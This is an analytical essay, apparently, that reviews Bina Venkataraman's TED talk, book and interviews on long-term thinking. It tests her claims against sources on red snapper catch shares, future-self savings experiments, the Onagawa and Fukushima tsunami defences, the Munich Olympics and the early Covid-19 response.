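# Bina Venkataraman's talks and interviews on long-term thinking and technological risk

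## Who Bina Venkataraman is and why she thinks foresight fails

Bina Venkataraman is an American journalist and science policy adviser who writes and speaks about why people and institutions plan badly for the future. She was born in 1979 and grew up in Wooster, Ohio. She worked on the science desks of The New York Times and The Boston Globe in the late 2000s, then directed global policy initiatives for most of the next decade at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre affiliated with Harvard and MIT. From 2013 to 2015 she took leave to work in the Obama White House as senior adviser for climate change innovation, helping companies, communities and government prepare for heat waves, droughts and coastal storms. She has taught in MIT's programme on science, technology and society since 2011.

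In November 2019, a few months before the Covid-19 pandemic, she took over the editorial page of The Boston Globe. In December 2022 The Washington Post announced that it was hiring her to write a column about the future, and she later also became its editor-at-large for strategy and innovation. Some online biographies still list her as a Post columnist, but her role there ended in August 2025, according to her website, and her speakers' bureau, Stern Strategy Group, described her as a former columnist by that November. In October 2026 her website listed her as chief investment impact and strategy officer of an unnamed philanthropic fund that backs public-interest information "in the age of AI".

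Her book, *The Optimist's Telescope: Thinking Ahead in a Reckless Age*, came out on 27 August 2019. It covers individuals and families, then businesses, then societies, with examples of both failure and success in planning ahead at each level. She argues that recklessness about the future is not a fixed human trait. In her view, people often have the information they need but lack the judgment to use it, and they can change the conditions that impair their judgment. The title alludes to the economist A. C. Pigou, who in 1920 attributed shortsightedness to a faulty "telescopic faculty", as Robert Frank explained in a New York Times review quoted in David Rosenthal's *The Optimist's Telescope: Review* (2019).

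### The TED talk and its three mistakes

Venkataraman gave the short version of this argument on 19 April 2019, in the final session of the TED conference in Vancouver. TED published the recording, *The power to think ahead in a reckless age*, on 22 August, five days before the book came out. The talk lasts twelve and a half minutes, and according to Amara's transcript, she completes her diagnosis in under three. She spends most of the rest on remedies and on her great-grandfather's musical instrument, which her grandmother gave her. She uses the instrument as a metaphor for what one generation owes the next.

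Venkataraman starts from the human ability to imagine future events and relive past ones, which psychologists call mental time travel. She credits it with more or less all of civilisation, from farming to Magna Carta to the internet, because somebody had to imagine each of them first. She doesn't defend this very large claim, but her argument needs only a modest part of it, that people are able to think ahead. Since they visibly fail to do so, something must be getting in the way, and she says it is the design of communities, businesses and institutions.

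That step has a gap, because being able to do something doesn't make a person inclined to do it. Somebody may picture her own retirement in perfect detail and still want the money now. The argument therefore depends on the three mistakes, which are supposed to show that institutions do the damage.

The first is measuring the wrong things. Quarterly profits and the near-term share price are often poor guides to whether a company will gain market share or invent anything, and test scores are poor guides to whether a child is learning and staying curious. On the podcast Curious Minds, also in 2019, she added step counters and small temperature fluctuations to the list and called such data "not always a great proxy" for what people want in the long run.

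Metrics can miss a problem, and in one case from Venkataraman's book, the problem also made the metrics look better. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, microfinance companies, which make small loans to poor borrowers, tracked the number of new loans and the default rate. Both figures looked healthy because borrowers were taking out new loans to pay off old ones, which increased lending and kept defaults low while a debt crisis developed.

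Something similar happened in American schools under No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that judged schools by test results. Teachers taught to the test, and some teachers and principals cheated by correcting pupils' answers. Economists call this Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Venkataraman doesn't use the term in the talk, but it describes the mechanism behind her examples.

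It also shows why the mistake is hard to correct. Montessori schooling is one of her alternatives to teaching by test, but as Rosenthal points out, its results are harder to measure, which makes a wide rollout harder to justify. An education authority that drops a bad measure still needs a way to find out which schools are failing, and short-term measures survive partly because they are cheap and produce results in time to use.

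The second mistake Venkataraman identifies is rewarding the wrong things. People celebrate political and business leaders for cleaning up a recent disaster or making an announcement. That gives leaders no reason to prevent the next disaster, or to fund flood protection or research that will bring benefits after they have left. She makes the same complaint about companies. The book-summary service getAbstract quotes her blaming organisations for "rewarding firefighting instead of the prevention of fires". In a later interview, *Bina Venkataraman Talks Future Goals & Forward Thinking*, she gives quarterly earnings and ribbon cuttings as examples of what people wrongly reward.

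Drawing on work by the economist John Graham, Venkataraman writes in her book that shareholders lose more when executives make bad long-term decisions to lift near-term profits, which is legal and routine, than they lose to corporate fraud. Sometimes institutions even penalize people for foresight. In 1998 Thailand's chief meteorologist, Smith Dharmasaroja, argued for a network of sirens to warn of tsunamis. His superiors thought the sirens might deter tourists, and the government replaced him. Six years later the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, thousands of them in coastal Thailand.

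In practice, this mistake is hard to separate from the one about measurement. When someone prevents a disaster, there is nothing to see. Voters and boards can reward prevention only if someone estimates what would have happened without it, and such estimates are easy to dispute. Changing what people praise therefore requires first estimating harm that never occurred, which is much harder than replacing a quarterly target with a five-year one.

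The third mistake is failing to imagine what could happen. When people do think about the future, Venkataraman says, they try to predict exactly what comes next, "whether we're using horoscopes or algorithms", and spend much less time on the range of things that might happen. She points to the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when health officials acted late despite early warnings and predictive tools, and to well-off people who see an accurate hurricane forecast and don't prepare.

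Scenario planning is supposed to correct this by having planners work through several futures instead of one. But Peter Schwartz, whose Global Business Network ran such exercises for large corporations over decades, told Venkataraman that participants are tempted to pick the scenario they like best or think most likely and plan only for that one, which turns the exercise back into a forecast. One technique she recommends against this is "prospective hindsight", in which a group assumes that some outcome has already happened and tries to explain why. The group then stops debating how likely the outcome is and has to consider what its present choices might lead to.

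### Foresight and forecasting

The third mistake involves the book's central distinction, between forecasting and foresight. Forecasting is estimating what will happen, by any method. Foresight, as Venkataraman uses the word, is the judgment to act well on what one knows about the future, including how uncertain it is. The Kirkus review of *The Optimist's Telescope* quotes her: "A good forecast, it turns out, is not the same as good foresight."

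Her own Lyme disease, which she described to the Boston broadcaster GBH in 2019, shows the difference on a small scale. She went hiking in New York's Hudson Valley, knowing that Lyme disease was common there, and wore no tick repellent. Afterwards she found a rash on her leg and did nothing about it. Eight months later her knee swelled to the size of a grapefruit, and she needed intravenous antibiotics and months of treatment. A better map of tick density would not have helped, since she already knew the risk. (The example is a little less clean than it looks. The rash lacked the bullseye pattern that people associate with a tick bite, so at the second stage she was misreading an ambiguous sign as well as ignoring a clear one.)

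Better data can fail to produce better decisions because people need more than an accurate forecast to act. They also have to take the threat seriously, have the means to act, and have some reason to act now. Where one of these is lacking, money spent on accuracy achieves very little. In the book, Venkataraman argues that people take most seriously the threats they can most vividly imagine, and that the odds count for less. She therefore suggests, as Kirkus Reviews mentions, that weather forecasters show images of past disasters when they predict a storm, which might make people believe the forecast even though the images add nothing to it.

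Venkataraman's claim is about data *alone*, so it isn't a case against forecasting. People need a forecast to evacuate before a hurricane. She also says only that "many" decisions go wrong for lack of judgment, which leaves plenty that go wrong for lack of knowledge.

Her method can't show how many fall on each side. She mostly works backwards from disasters to the warnings that came before them, and nearly every disaster has some. A fair test would also count the warnings that people ignored without consequence, because an official who acted on every alarm would waste a great deal of money and soon lose the public's trust. The sirens in Thailand look like an obvious purchase now, but to decide whether the refusal in 1998 was bad judgment or just bad luck, we would need to know how strong the case looked then compared with everything else the government was being asked to fund. The reason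 the superiors gave, tourism, does suggest that they never seriously made that comparison.

### Institutions or human nature

Venkataraman mostly attributes failures of foresight to people's surroundings, whereas Pigou attributed them to a defect in people themselves. Her view is based partly on what she saw in government. The European's *Shape the things to come* reports her view that the people she met who wanted to plan for the future and couldn't were stopped by "the conditions and environments they inhabited", not by their innate nature. Her testimony is useful evidence about people who already wanted to plan, but weak evidence about those who never cared to.

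The book has better evidence from cases where the same people decide differently in different conditions. The behavioural scientists Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir link scarcity of money, time or attention to a narrow focus on the present. On this account, a borrower who seems reckless when poor might seem shrewd with more money. Kent McIntosh and Erik Girvan, at the University of Oregon, track disciplinary incidents in schools and find that rash decisions are more common at predictable times, such as the end of the day or week, when teachers are tired, or after a missed lunch. If missing lunch worsens a teacher's judgment, her character can't be the whole explanation, and the school can help by making sure she has time to eat.

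But the same findings show a weakness that people seem to share and that the conditions only trigger. Venkataraman grants this in the book, where she writes that it is "human nature" to rely on mental shortcuts and gut feelings, and that people have to imagine the future while they feel today's wants as a craving. Her position in the book is therefore more moderate than in her TED talk. Human nature pulls people towards the present, and institutions strengthen or weaken that pull. This view seems right, though it is much less stirring than her claim in the talk that the three mistakes are "all avoidable".

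Rosenthal, an engineer who works on preserving digital records, presses this point. Venkataraman interviewed him for the book, so he is hardly a hostile reader. He finds her successes impressive but doubts that they scale. For instance, doctors can curb a colleague's over-prescribing of antibiotics by reviewing suspect prescriptions with him in person, but even hospitals with dedicated teams lack the staff to do this throughout the building all year.

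Rosenthal's sharpest example is Eagle Capital Management, a patient investment firm that lagged for five years and then more than made up the loss in 1999 and 2000. Between 1998 and 2018 it averaged over 13 per cent a year, more than double the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. He notes that Eagle did well because its competitors were doing something else. If they had all been as patient, Eagle would have had no bargains to buy. Eagle's success proves that long-term thinking is possible for someone, but not that everyone can do it at once.

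His second, more fundamental objection is to the premise that decision-makers have good information. The tobacco industry, and then the fossil fuel industry, spent heavily for decades to confuse the public about the harm their products did. Rosenthal argues that when the consequences of a decision threaten a few powerful companies, one can't assume the people deciding know those consequences. He also cites a study in *Nature* by Joshua Plotkin, Alexander Stewart and colleagues on what they call information gerrymandering. Using a mathematical model and experiments with thousands of people, they found that the structure of a social network can by itself bias a group's vote, even when nobody spreads false news.

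Weak imagination is not the main problem for a voter who hears the facts about smoking or climate change alongside a well-funded denial, and picturing the future more vividly won't tell him which to believe. Venkataraman's claim could still be literally true, since the facts were public for anyone who looked, but reading it that way makes it less useful. "Mistake" may also be the wrong word. An executive who raises this quarter's profit and collects his bonus has made no mistake from his own point of view, and neither has a company that delays regulation by twenty years, because both get what they want and other people bear the harm.

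Venkataraman does not seem to have answered Rosenthal directly. She more or less concedes the point about scale. On Curious Minds she said that change would not be easy in every case and could not come right away, and she called the book a roadmap. She has less to offer on power. The last of the book's five closing lessons is to demand and design better institutions. In the talk she mentions in passing that some states have freed their elections from the immediate interests of campaign financiers, but she does not explain how reformers defeated supporters of the old rules. Her current job, at a fund that invests in trustworthy public information, relates more closely to Rosenthal's worry than anything she said on stage in 2019.

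## Climate change and her tools for thinking ahead, 2019 to early 2020

Venkataraman says *The Optimist's Telescope* grew out of her frustration in the White House, where she warned business leaders and mayors about coming droughts and wildfires, and they believed the science but did nothing about it. In *Crazy Times, Sane Decisions* (Scott, 2020), she says a business leader would typically reply that his shareholders and board held him accountable "for what I do in the quarter", not for what he did over ten years.

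She also came to think that people worried about the climate, herself included, had been talking about it badly. In *Bina Venkataraman Talks Future Goals & Forward Thinking*, she says that warnings of impending doom often make people "turn away and live like there's no tomorrow", and that people need to know that what they do at home, at work and in the voting booth makes a difference. This is plausible, because frightened people may act if they can see something to do, but otherwise may find it easier to stop thinking about the problem. Long Now Boston's *Long-Term Thinking—a Short-Term Priority* (2020), the organisers' summary of an event with her on 2 March 2020, includes similar advice to picture the future in which we solve the problem and not to try to scare people with dystopian stories.

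Her point about doom applies better to the general public than to the business leader. He took the warning seriously rather than turning away in fear, and he presumably had the means to act, but nobody was going to reward him for it. A more hopeful presentation would not have changed his situation.

The evidence on whether messages of doom backfire is mixed. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, a 2025 study of how hard people will work to limit climate change, reports some evidence in favour of "doom and gloom" messages. Motivation rose more consistently when interventions made climate change feel closer or challenged people's tendency to defend the existing system. Venkataraman says only that doom "can often" backfire, so the result doesn't refute her, but it does suggest that gloom is sometimes useful.

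Her remedies are meant for both audiences. She set out three of them in the TED talk and presented the book's practical tactics on tour the following winter. She gave the talk *Long-Term Thinking in a Distracted World* (Venkataraman, 2020) at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco on 15 January for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

### Making the long-term choice pay now

The remedy that best fits the business leader is to make long-term choices profitable in the short run. Her main example in the TED talk is Wes Jackson, a farmer she spent time with in Kansas. Most farming strips away fertile topsoil that later generations will need. Jackson and a group of scientists bred perennial grains, whose deep roots hold the soil in place. But protecting soil for later generations doesn't help a farmer pay this year's bills, so the group also worked to raise the grains' yields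 and looked for companies that would make cereal and beer from them.

If a perennial field yields half as much as a wheat field, the farmer needs roughly twice the price per bushel to earn the same, less whatever he saves by not replanting every year. A brewer selling an unusual beer might pay that, but a company buying flour for cheap bread won't. The speciality market can support the first farmers while breeders improve the crop, but it probably can't support a whole farm belt unless the breeders succeed.

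George Washington Carver, the agricultural scientist, did something similar in Alabama in the early twentieth century. Poor sharecroppers were getting less and less cotton from their fields. According to Amara's transcript of the talk, Carver knew that growing peanuts would replenish the soil and improve the cotton a few years later. He also knew that the peanuts had to make money in the meantime, so he developed his well-known 300 uses for them, including recipes and products. The immediate income mattered even more than Venkataraman suggests, because sharecroppers didn't own their land and couldn't be sure of still being there when the cotton recovered.

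In both cases the farmer had something to sell. A mayor who prepares for drought or wildfire usually doesn't, so someone has to create a reward, perhaps through a grant or a lower insurance premium. Venkataraman's own example is a savings plan linked to a lottery, which gives savers the excitement of a possible prize now while their money builds up.

### Shared heirlooms and the red snapper

Her second remedy starts with her great-grandfather's instrument, a bowed string instrument called a dilruba. He was a music and art critic, and he kept it safe by giving it to her grandmother at a time when his wife was pawning the family's belongings. Venkataraman says it doesn't really belong to her and that her job is to look after it for whoever comes next. (She is not much of a player. By her own account it sounds like a dying cat.)

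Venkataraman wants communities to treat some resources as shared heirlooms, an idea that draws on the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss's work on fairness between generations. She thinks laws alone aren't enough because a later government can repeal them. The Grand Canyon's protection also depends on each generation continuing to visit and form its own memories there, so that a politician who called the park a waste of resources would face an outcry.

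In *Short-Term Decision Making Is Destroying Us. Here’s How to Truly Plan Ahead*, an interview with Francis, she extends the idea to aquifers, the oceans and the atmosphere. That is a big step, because families don't visit the atmosphere with their children, and people can overuse a resource even when they feel affection for it.

Her fishing examples are about overuse. Lobster fishermen on Mexico's Pacific coast have protected their harvest for nearly a century by measuring the catch and leaving breeding lobsters in the sea. She says more than 30 North American fisheries do something "vaguely similar" with catch shares, which give each holder a set portion of the total allowed catch. Her favourite case is red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico.

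When regulators set only an overall limit, every boat races to catch as much as possible before the limit is reached, because any fish it leaves will go to a competitor. A catch share removes the race, and it also changes what a fisher gains from a larger stock. The official figures in NOAA Fisheries' *History of Management of Gulf of America Red Snapper*, by the federal agency that manages the fishery, make it possible to work out an example. Commercial boats get 51 per cent of the total quota, so a fisher with 1 per cent of the commercial portion would have these amounts:

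| Year | Total quota (million pounds) | Her 1 per cent of the commercial portion (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, before catch shares | 9.12 | about 46,500 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 25,500 |
| 2018 | 13.81 | about 70,400 |

She gives up about 21,000 pounds a year at first and ends up with about 24,000 more than she started with. Without a share, she would have taken the same cut and then had to race everyone else for the extra fish. She can also sell the share, so she gains from the recovery even if she retires before it is complete.

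But the share gives her very little reason to hold back *on her own*. If she leaves 1,000 pounds of fish in the water and they breed enough to raise a later commercial quota by 1,500 pounds, her portion of the increase is 15 pounds. The overall limit still protects the fish, and somebody has to enforce it. The share does give her a reason to want a sensible limit, which is valuable because fishers who expect to lose from a limit will lobby against it.

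Long Now Boston's summary of Venkataraman's talk wrongly dates the development of catch shares for the Gulf red snapper fishery to 2004. The error may come from a February 2004 rule, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf of Mexico, and South Atlantic* (2004), which only set out how to hold a referendum on a possible programme. The regional council adopted the programme in March 2006, after fishermen backed it with 87 per cent of the weighted vote, according to Environmental Defense's *Gulf Fishery Approves Red Snapper IFQ Plan* (2006), a press release from a group that had campaigned for it. The programme took effect on 1 January 2007.

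Venkataraman told Francis that the fishery was "on the brink of extinction in 2005". The stock was badly depleted that year, but its low point came earlier. In 1990 it was producing about 2 per cent of the eggs that an unfished population would. By 2005 the figure was 4.7 per cent, still far below the target of 26 per cent, and by 2018 it had reached 20 per cent.

It is hard to say how much of this recovery is due to catch shares, because regulators made other changes at about the same time. They cut the total quota by 45 per cent, lowered the limit for recreational anglers from five fish to two, and restricted shrimp trawling, which kills large numbers of young snapper. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Gulf of Mexico Red Snapper Management* credits the recovery largely to the shrimp measures. The foundation argues the anglers' side and has an interest in playing down the commercial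 programme, but the shrimp measures were substantial, with an original target of 74 per cent less trawling in the affected waters than in 2001 to 2003.

The case that catch shares changed the fishers' *behaviour* is much stronger. *The Gulf of Mexico Red Snapper IFQ Program* (Agar, Stephen and Strelcheck, 2014) found that over the first five years the number of vessels fell by 17 per cent and fishing trips by 29 per cent, while the commercial fishery stayed open all year for the first time in two decades. The price of a quota share, which is a claim on future catches, rose by 145 per cent after inflation. Recreational anglers, who fished the same stock without individual shares, exceeded their quota in every year from 2007 to 2013 except 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The comparison isn't perfect, since regulators can track a few hundred commercial boats more easily than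 a much larger number of anglers. Venkataraman says the fishermen's families are thriving, but the smaller fleet suggests that some fishermen had left the business.

The atmosphere is a harder case than the snapper. Several governments have capped emissions and divided the total into tradable permits. Such a cap can work for the climate, but it doesn't give emitters the selfish reason to support it that fishers have. Fish breed, so a fisher who accepts a smaller catch now can expect a larger one within her career. A company that cuts its emissions gets no larger allowance later, because much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries.

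### Letters, older faces and a dying reef

Venkataraman's remaining remedy relies on imagination. She told Francis about two behavioural economists, both mothers, whose project (DearTomorrow, according to the Long Now Boston summary) invites people to write letters to their future children, grandchildren or selves, to be opened in 50 years. Picturing the reader's life in some detail is supposed to produce what she calls imaginative empathy, or concern for that person in the future. She told Scott that letters to her own older self helped her decide not to have a child. Writing them made her realise that she would later want children around her, and that she could have this by investing more in her nieces and nephews.

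A more elaborate version uses a computer to show people their own older faces. Scott describes students who watched an aged double copy their movements in a virtual mirror and became more willing to save than students who looked at photographs of older people or read about the importance of saving. The original experiments, by Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, published in 2011, didn't use those comparisons. There were four of them, all small:

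| Study | Participants | What the comparison group saw | Result for those who saw their older selves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, average age 20 | Their current face, in virtual reality | Put $172 of an imaginary $1,000 into retirement, against $80 (d = 0.52) |
| 2 | 21, average age 20 | Another person's aged face, in virtual reality | More patient choices across three money tasks (p = 0.056) |
| 3a | 42 students | Their current face, online, looking happier or sadder as they changed their savings rate | Saved 6.76 per cent of pay, against 5.20 (d = 0.77) |
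| 3b | 40 adults aged 18 to 35 | Their current face, online, with a neutral expression | Saved 6.17 per cent of pay, against 4.41 (d = 0.74) |

Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These are respectable effects, but the evidence for them is weak. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the older face made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In Study 2 it is just above that. In Study 1 it is 0.035, but only because Hershfield and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Nearly all the money was imaginary. Participants also made their choices during or soon after seeing the faces, so the experiments couldn't show how long the effect lasts.

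Hershfield later helped run a far larger test with real savings. In August 2018 Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, randomly divided 48,853 Mexican account holders into two groups. One group received eight messages inviting them to take a selfie and see themselves about 20 years older, and the other received ordinary reminders to save. In the selfie group 412 people (1.7 per cent) made a one-off contribution, against 355 (1.5 per cent) in the other. The selfie messages had no significant effect on the two main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance: sign-ups for regular deposits, which matter more for a pension, and the share of people who made any voluntary contribution. The researchers added one-off contributions to the analysis later.

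The messages were so cheap that even an effect this small may make them worth sending. Robalino and colleagues estimate that a nationwide version would produce about 470 pesos of savings for every peso spent. But they can't tell whether the older face made people care about their future selves or just made them notice the message. Venkataraman could not have known these results when she wrote the book. They don't contradict the laboratory findings, but they do make the effect look much less important.

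The effect may not last, either. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 321 first-year students in the Netherlands. Two groups did three weeks of exercises with a version of themselves ten years older, one using a phone app and the other a headset, while a third group only set goals. The exercises made students feel closer to their future selves, and those with headsets met more of their weekly goals. Six months later, the three groups were equally future-oriented, and the exercises had made no difference to self-defeating behaviour or grades.

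According to the Long Now Boston summary, Venkataraman described a virtual tour of a coral reef before and after its decline. Markowitz, Laha and colleagues (2018) tested a similar reef simulation in *Immersive Virtual Reality Field Trips Facilitate Learning About Climate Change*. In one version, the participant becomes a coral and watches its body dissolve as the sea grows more acidic. It ends with the reef restored and a narrator explaining that there is still time, in line with Venkataraman's advice about doom.

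Nineteen high-school students who tried the experience raised their average score on a 12-point test of ocean acidification from about 2 to 5, and still averaged 4.4 four weeks later, but their attitudes to the environment didn't change. In a second experiment, with 47 university students, average environmental concern rose from 4.77 to 5.16 on a seven-point scale, measured straight after the experience. The clearest benefit was therefore knowledge. This is a problem for Venkataraman's case, because the business leaders and mayors she spoke of already had that knowledge.

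Letters look more promising. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, from 2025, reports a test of 17 ways to motivate people. Writing to a member of a future generation was broadly effective on all three main measures, which were people's intentions to act, their belief that acting would help, and their intentions to share information. But these are mostly intentions, and people can show an interest in the future without acting on it. In the Mexican trial, 28 per cent of those invited to meet their older selves took a selfie, 10.5 per cent clicked through to the savings page, and 1.7 per cent made a one-off payment.

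Saving for a pension also differs from cutting emissions in that the saver gets all the money back, whereas someone who gives up flying gets almost none of the benefit. Caring about one's future self is therefore a weak reason to cut emissions on one's own, but it might be a better reason to support a policy that makes everybody cut them.

### What individuals can do about institutions

An executive who writes a moving letter to his granddaughter still has to answer to his board. Venkataraman more or less accepts this. When Francis said that many people feel helpless, she replied that acting alone has "a marginal effect" and that people should act with others. She wants them to do the imaginative exercises while they are choosing a candidate or deciding where to volunteer. The exercises are therefore partly a way of getting people to demand different institutions, so they can't be judged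 only by their small effects on private behaviour.

Besides catch shares, her institutional tools include campaign-finance rules and patient investment firms. Patient investors most directly address the problem facing the business leader in her story, because they change who judges him and when. For mayors, the equivalent would be voters or state governments that reward preparation.

Her best example of citizens getting their way is from Richland County, South Carolina, where developers proposed, and lobbied heavily for, a billion-dollar "city within a city" on a floodplain that only agricultural levees protected from the river. Residents organised, some local politicians took their side, and together they used existing law to stop the project. The case shows that short-term financial interests don't always win, but it was relatively easy because the people at risk lived nearby, could vote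 in the county, and had a law to rely on. Many of the people whom climate change will hurt most live in other countries or haven't been born.

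## Disasters and the Covid-19 pandemic as tests of foresight, 2020 to 2023

Before Covid-19, Venkataraman's example of a mishandled epidemic was Ebola. According to Amara's transcript of her TED talk, she says that the officials who had the warnings in 2014 "failed to fathom" that the outbreak would spread, and more than 11,000 people died. It is fairly easy to check whether officials had warnings but much harder to check whether they lacked imagination, because an official who acts late may have pictured the epidemic but had no money, staff or authority to respond. If we treat late action as proof of poor imagination, no late response could count against her explanation. Cases where we know something about what the decision-makers thought beforehand help to test it.

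### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, including its backup generators, and caused a meltdown. The Onagawa plant, 75 miles away and closer to the epicentre of the earthquake, withstood the disaster so well that townspeople took refuge in it. In the TED talk Venkataraman credits "just one engineer", Yanosuke Hirai, who knew that a tsunami had flooded his hometown shrine in the year 869. In the 1960s he fought to build the plant farther from the coast, on higher ground and with a higher sea wall.

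She uses the story to argue for collective memory, a community's lasting knowledge of past events. In TED Radio Hour's *Future You* (2025), a rebroadcast of a June 2023 episode, she adds the story of Murohama. In 869, people there fled to the top of a hill, and two waves swept over it and killed them. The survivors marked the spot, and later generations taught the story to schoolchildren.

The plant's owner, Tohoku Electric, gives a less heroic account. In *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, its engineers Sasagawa and Hirata (2012) report that the company first estimated a tsunami of about 3 metres from old documents and interviews with people on the coast. After comparing the options, it already favoured a site about 15 metres up, but it wanted expert advice on whether that was safe. Nine experts worked on the question between 1968 and 1980. They warned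 that an earthquake farther south, like those of 869 and 1611, might cause a higher tsunami than those of 1896 and 1933. They advised that about 15 metres would be enough, and the company built the plant at 14.8 metres.

Sasagawa and Hirata don't mention Hirai in their account of this decision, though he may well have argued for the same thing inside the company. Venkataraman seems right that the history of 869 mattered but wrong about "just one engineer". The correction helps her case for better institutions, because any company can set up a committee, but it can't count on employing someone who knows the relevant local history.

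In the 1980s, company employees looked for traces of the 869 tsunami on the Sendai Plain. They concluded that the water there had been only 2.5 to 3 metres high and that the 1611 tsunami must have been the bigger one at Onagawa. Their computer simulation of the 1611 tsunami gave a height of 9.1 metres, and a newer method in 2002 gave 13.6 metres. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high, and the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the site had less than a metre to spare. Some seawater still got in through a channel and partly flooded a basement.

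The sea would have covered the site if Tohoku Electric had built to its 1980s simulation, even with three metres added for safety. The plant survived because the company left a very wide margin above its own early estimate. Venkataraman doesn't use this example, but it is probably the best illustration of her distinction between foresight and forecasting.

There is an obvious objection to the comparison, which is that anyone can find a wise plant and a foolish plant after learning which one melted down. It helps to include every plant that the tsunami hit. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, give figures for four:

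| Plant | Tsunami height estimated before 2011 (m) | Height in 2011 (m) | Height of the plant (m) | Outside power lines damaged | Emergency diesel generators damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13 | 14.8 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 | 13 | 10 to 13 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 | 9 | 12 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 | 5 | 8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

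The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned both Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, and its estimate of tsunami height was even lower for Daini. These poor estimates left both plants exposed. The tsunami destroyed Daiichi, but Daini avoided a meltdown, largely through luck, because the wave there was four metres lower and some of its power supply survived.

We can also ask whether TEPCO's decision was bad given what people knew at the time. According to Long Now Boston's summary of Venkataraman's talk on 2 March 2020, the Fukushima plant's designers prepared for events that come once in a hundred years but ignored those that come once in a thousand years. A plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of experiencing such an event (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). An owner might accept that risk for a warehouse, but it is high for a reactor.

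Information about the risk was also available. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis refers to 19 earlier studies of the 869 tsunami. The Japanese researcher Koji Minoura studied such tsunamis for more than 20 years and warned that they struck the region about every thousand years. TEPCO told Frontline, for *Did this man predict the tsunami at Fukushima*, that it knew of his work. In *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami*, the geologist Okamura (2012) describes how he and his colleagues used sediment to estimate the size of the ancient earthquake. Their work warned of the danger, but they estimated a smaller earthquake than the one in 2011.

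Venkataraman says on TED Radio Hour that TEPCO "hadn't looked far enough into the past". That may be true of the original design, but by 2011 the company knew that history and had not acted on it in time. Perhaps its managers couldn't picture the wave. Synolakis and Kânoğlu blame mistakes in the hazard calculations and weak regulation. A strict regulator could have forced TEPCO to protect the plant whether or not its managers could picture the wave.

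### When memory misleads

Venkataraman also gave an example of collective memory doing harm. According to Long Now Boston's summary, the planners of the 1972 Munich Olympics were determined to erase the memory of Hitler's militarised Games of 1936, and they called theirs "the cheerful games". A security expert they had hired wrote a scenario, Situation 21, in which terrorists attacked the athletes' compound. The planners dismissed it, and terrorists carried out such an attack on 5 September 1972.

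This is an odd case of failed imagination, because the expert had already imagined the scenario for the planners. They were unwilling to take it seriously, and they had a motive, since visible security would have spoiled the impression they wanted to make. The number 21 suggests that the scenario was one of a series. Preparing fully for all of them might have produced the armed Games that everybody wanted to avoid, although better guards on the athletes' housing would probably have helped against several.

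The Munich example also makes it harder to say which memories people should act on. On TED Radio Hour, Venkataraman warns against reacting only to the latest disaster. After Fukushima, she says, Japan cut back its nuclear power and burned more gas and other fossil fuels, which worsened climate change. She advises looking further back, which would have helped TEPCO, but the Munich planners looked back 36 years and still drew the wrong lesson. The Murohama marker is more useful than a general memory of disaster because people learn from it where not to run.

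### Covid-19 in March 2020

Her earliest recorded remarks on Covid-19 covered here come from the same Long Now Boston event. According to the organisers' summary, she thought people were right to be scared and that the political response by countries across the world had been "relatively swift and thorough". That wording is the organisers' and may leave out a qualification. She also reportedly found the situation instructive, because the virus had revived memories of SARS, MERS and the 1918 influenza, and because advice about handwashing gave people something to do.

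By late March she was telling Scott, in an interview for Brown University's alumni magazine, that there had been "a failure of leadership" at the national level and "there has to be accountability". Her earlier judgment was about the whole world and this one was about the United States, so the two don't strictly conflict, but the American situation had also become much clearer in the meantime.

Until mid-March President Trump denied that the country faced a serious epidemic and compared the virus to seasonal flu, according to the BMJ article *Donald Trump*. He addressed the nation from the Oval Office on 11 March. The next day Howard (2020), in *Donald Trump's Willful Failure To Protect America*, wrote that cases were appearing from Los Angeles to Massachusetts and that the administration had mishandled the short time it had to prepare. On 13 March Venkataraman's editorial page ran "Trump's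 virulent state of denial", which readers discussed in The Boston Globe's *Preparing for the bumps ahead* (2020). Ten days later a Globe opinion piece, excerpted in KFF Health News' *Perspectives*, urged the president to use emergency powers over industry to relieve a shortage of medical supplies that his administration had allowed "to fester for months".

The Globe's best-known verdict came on 30 March, in an editorial headed "A president unfit for a pandemic". The Washington Examiner's *Boston Globe rips Trump as ‘unfit’ president with ‘blood on his hands’* reports that the editorial called much of the harm preventable and blamed "a colossal failure of leadership". The Hill's *Boston Globe editorial board says Trump has ‘blood on his hands’* adds that the board wanted a White House able to act "swiftly and competently" on testing. Venkataraman ran the editorial page, but the editorial was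 the board's, and an outsider can't tell which sentences, if any, are hers. She was milder when she spoke to Scott in her own name.

If the organisers reported her correctly, her remark on 2 March was too generous, since it came nearly six weeks after the first confirmed American case. I wouldn't hold it against her, because she was talking about many countries. But she had just published a book about ignored warnings, and even she apparently couldn't yet see how badly this one was being handled. That should make us a little more forgiving of the officials in her other stories.

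### Paying now for a hypothetical harm

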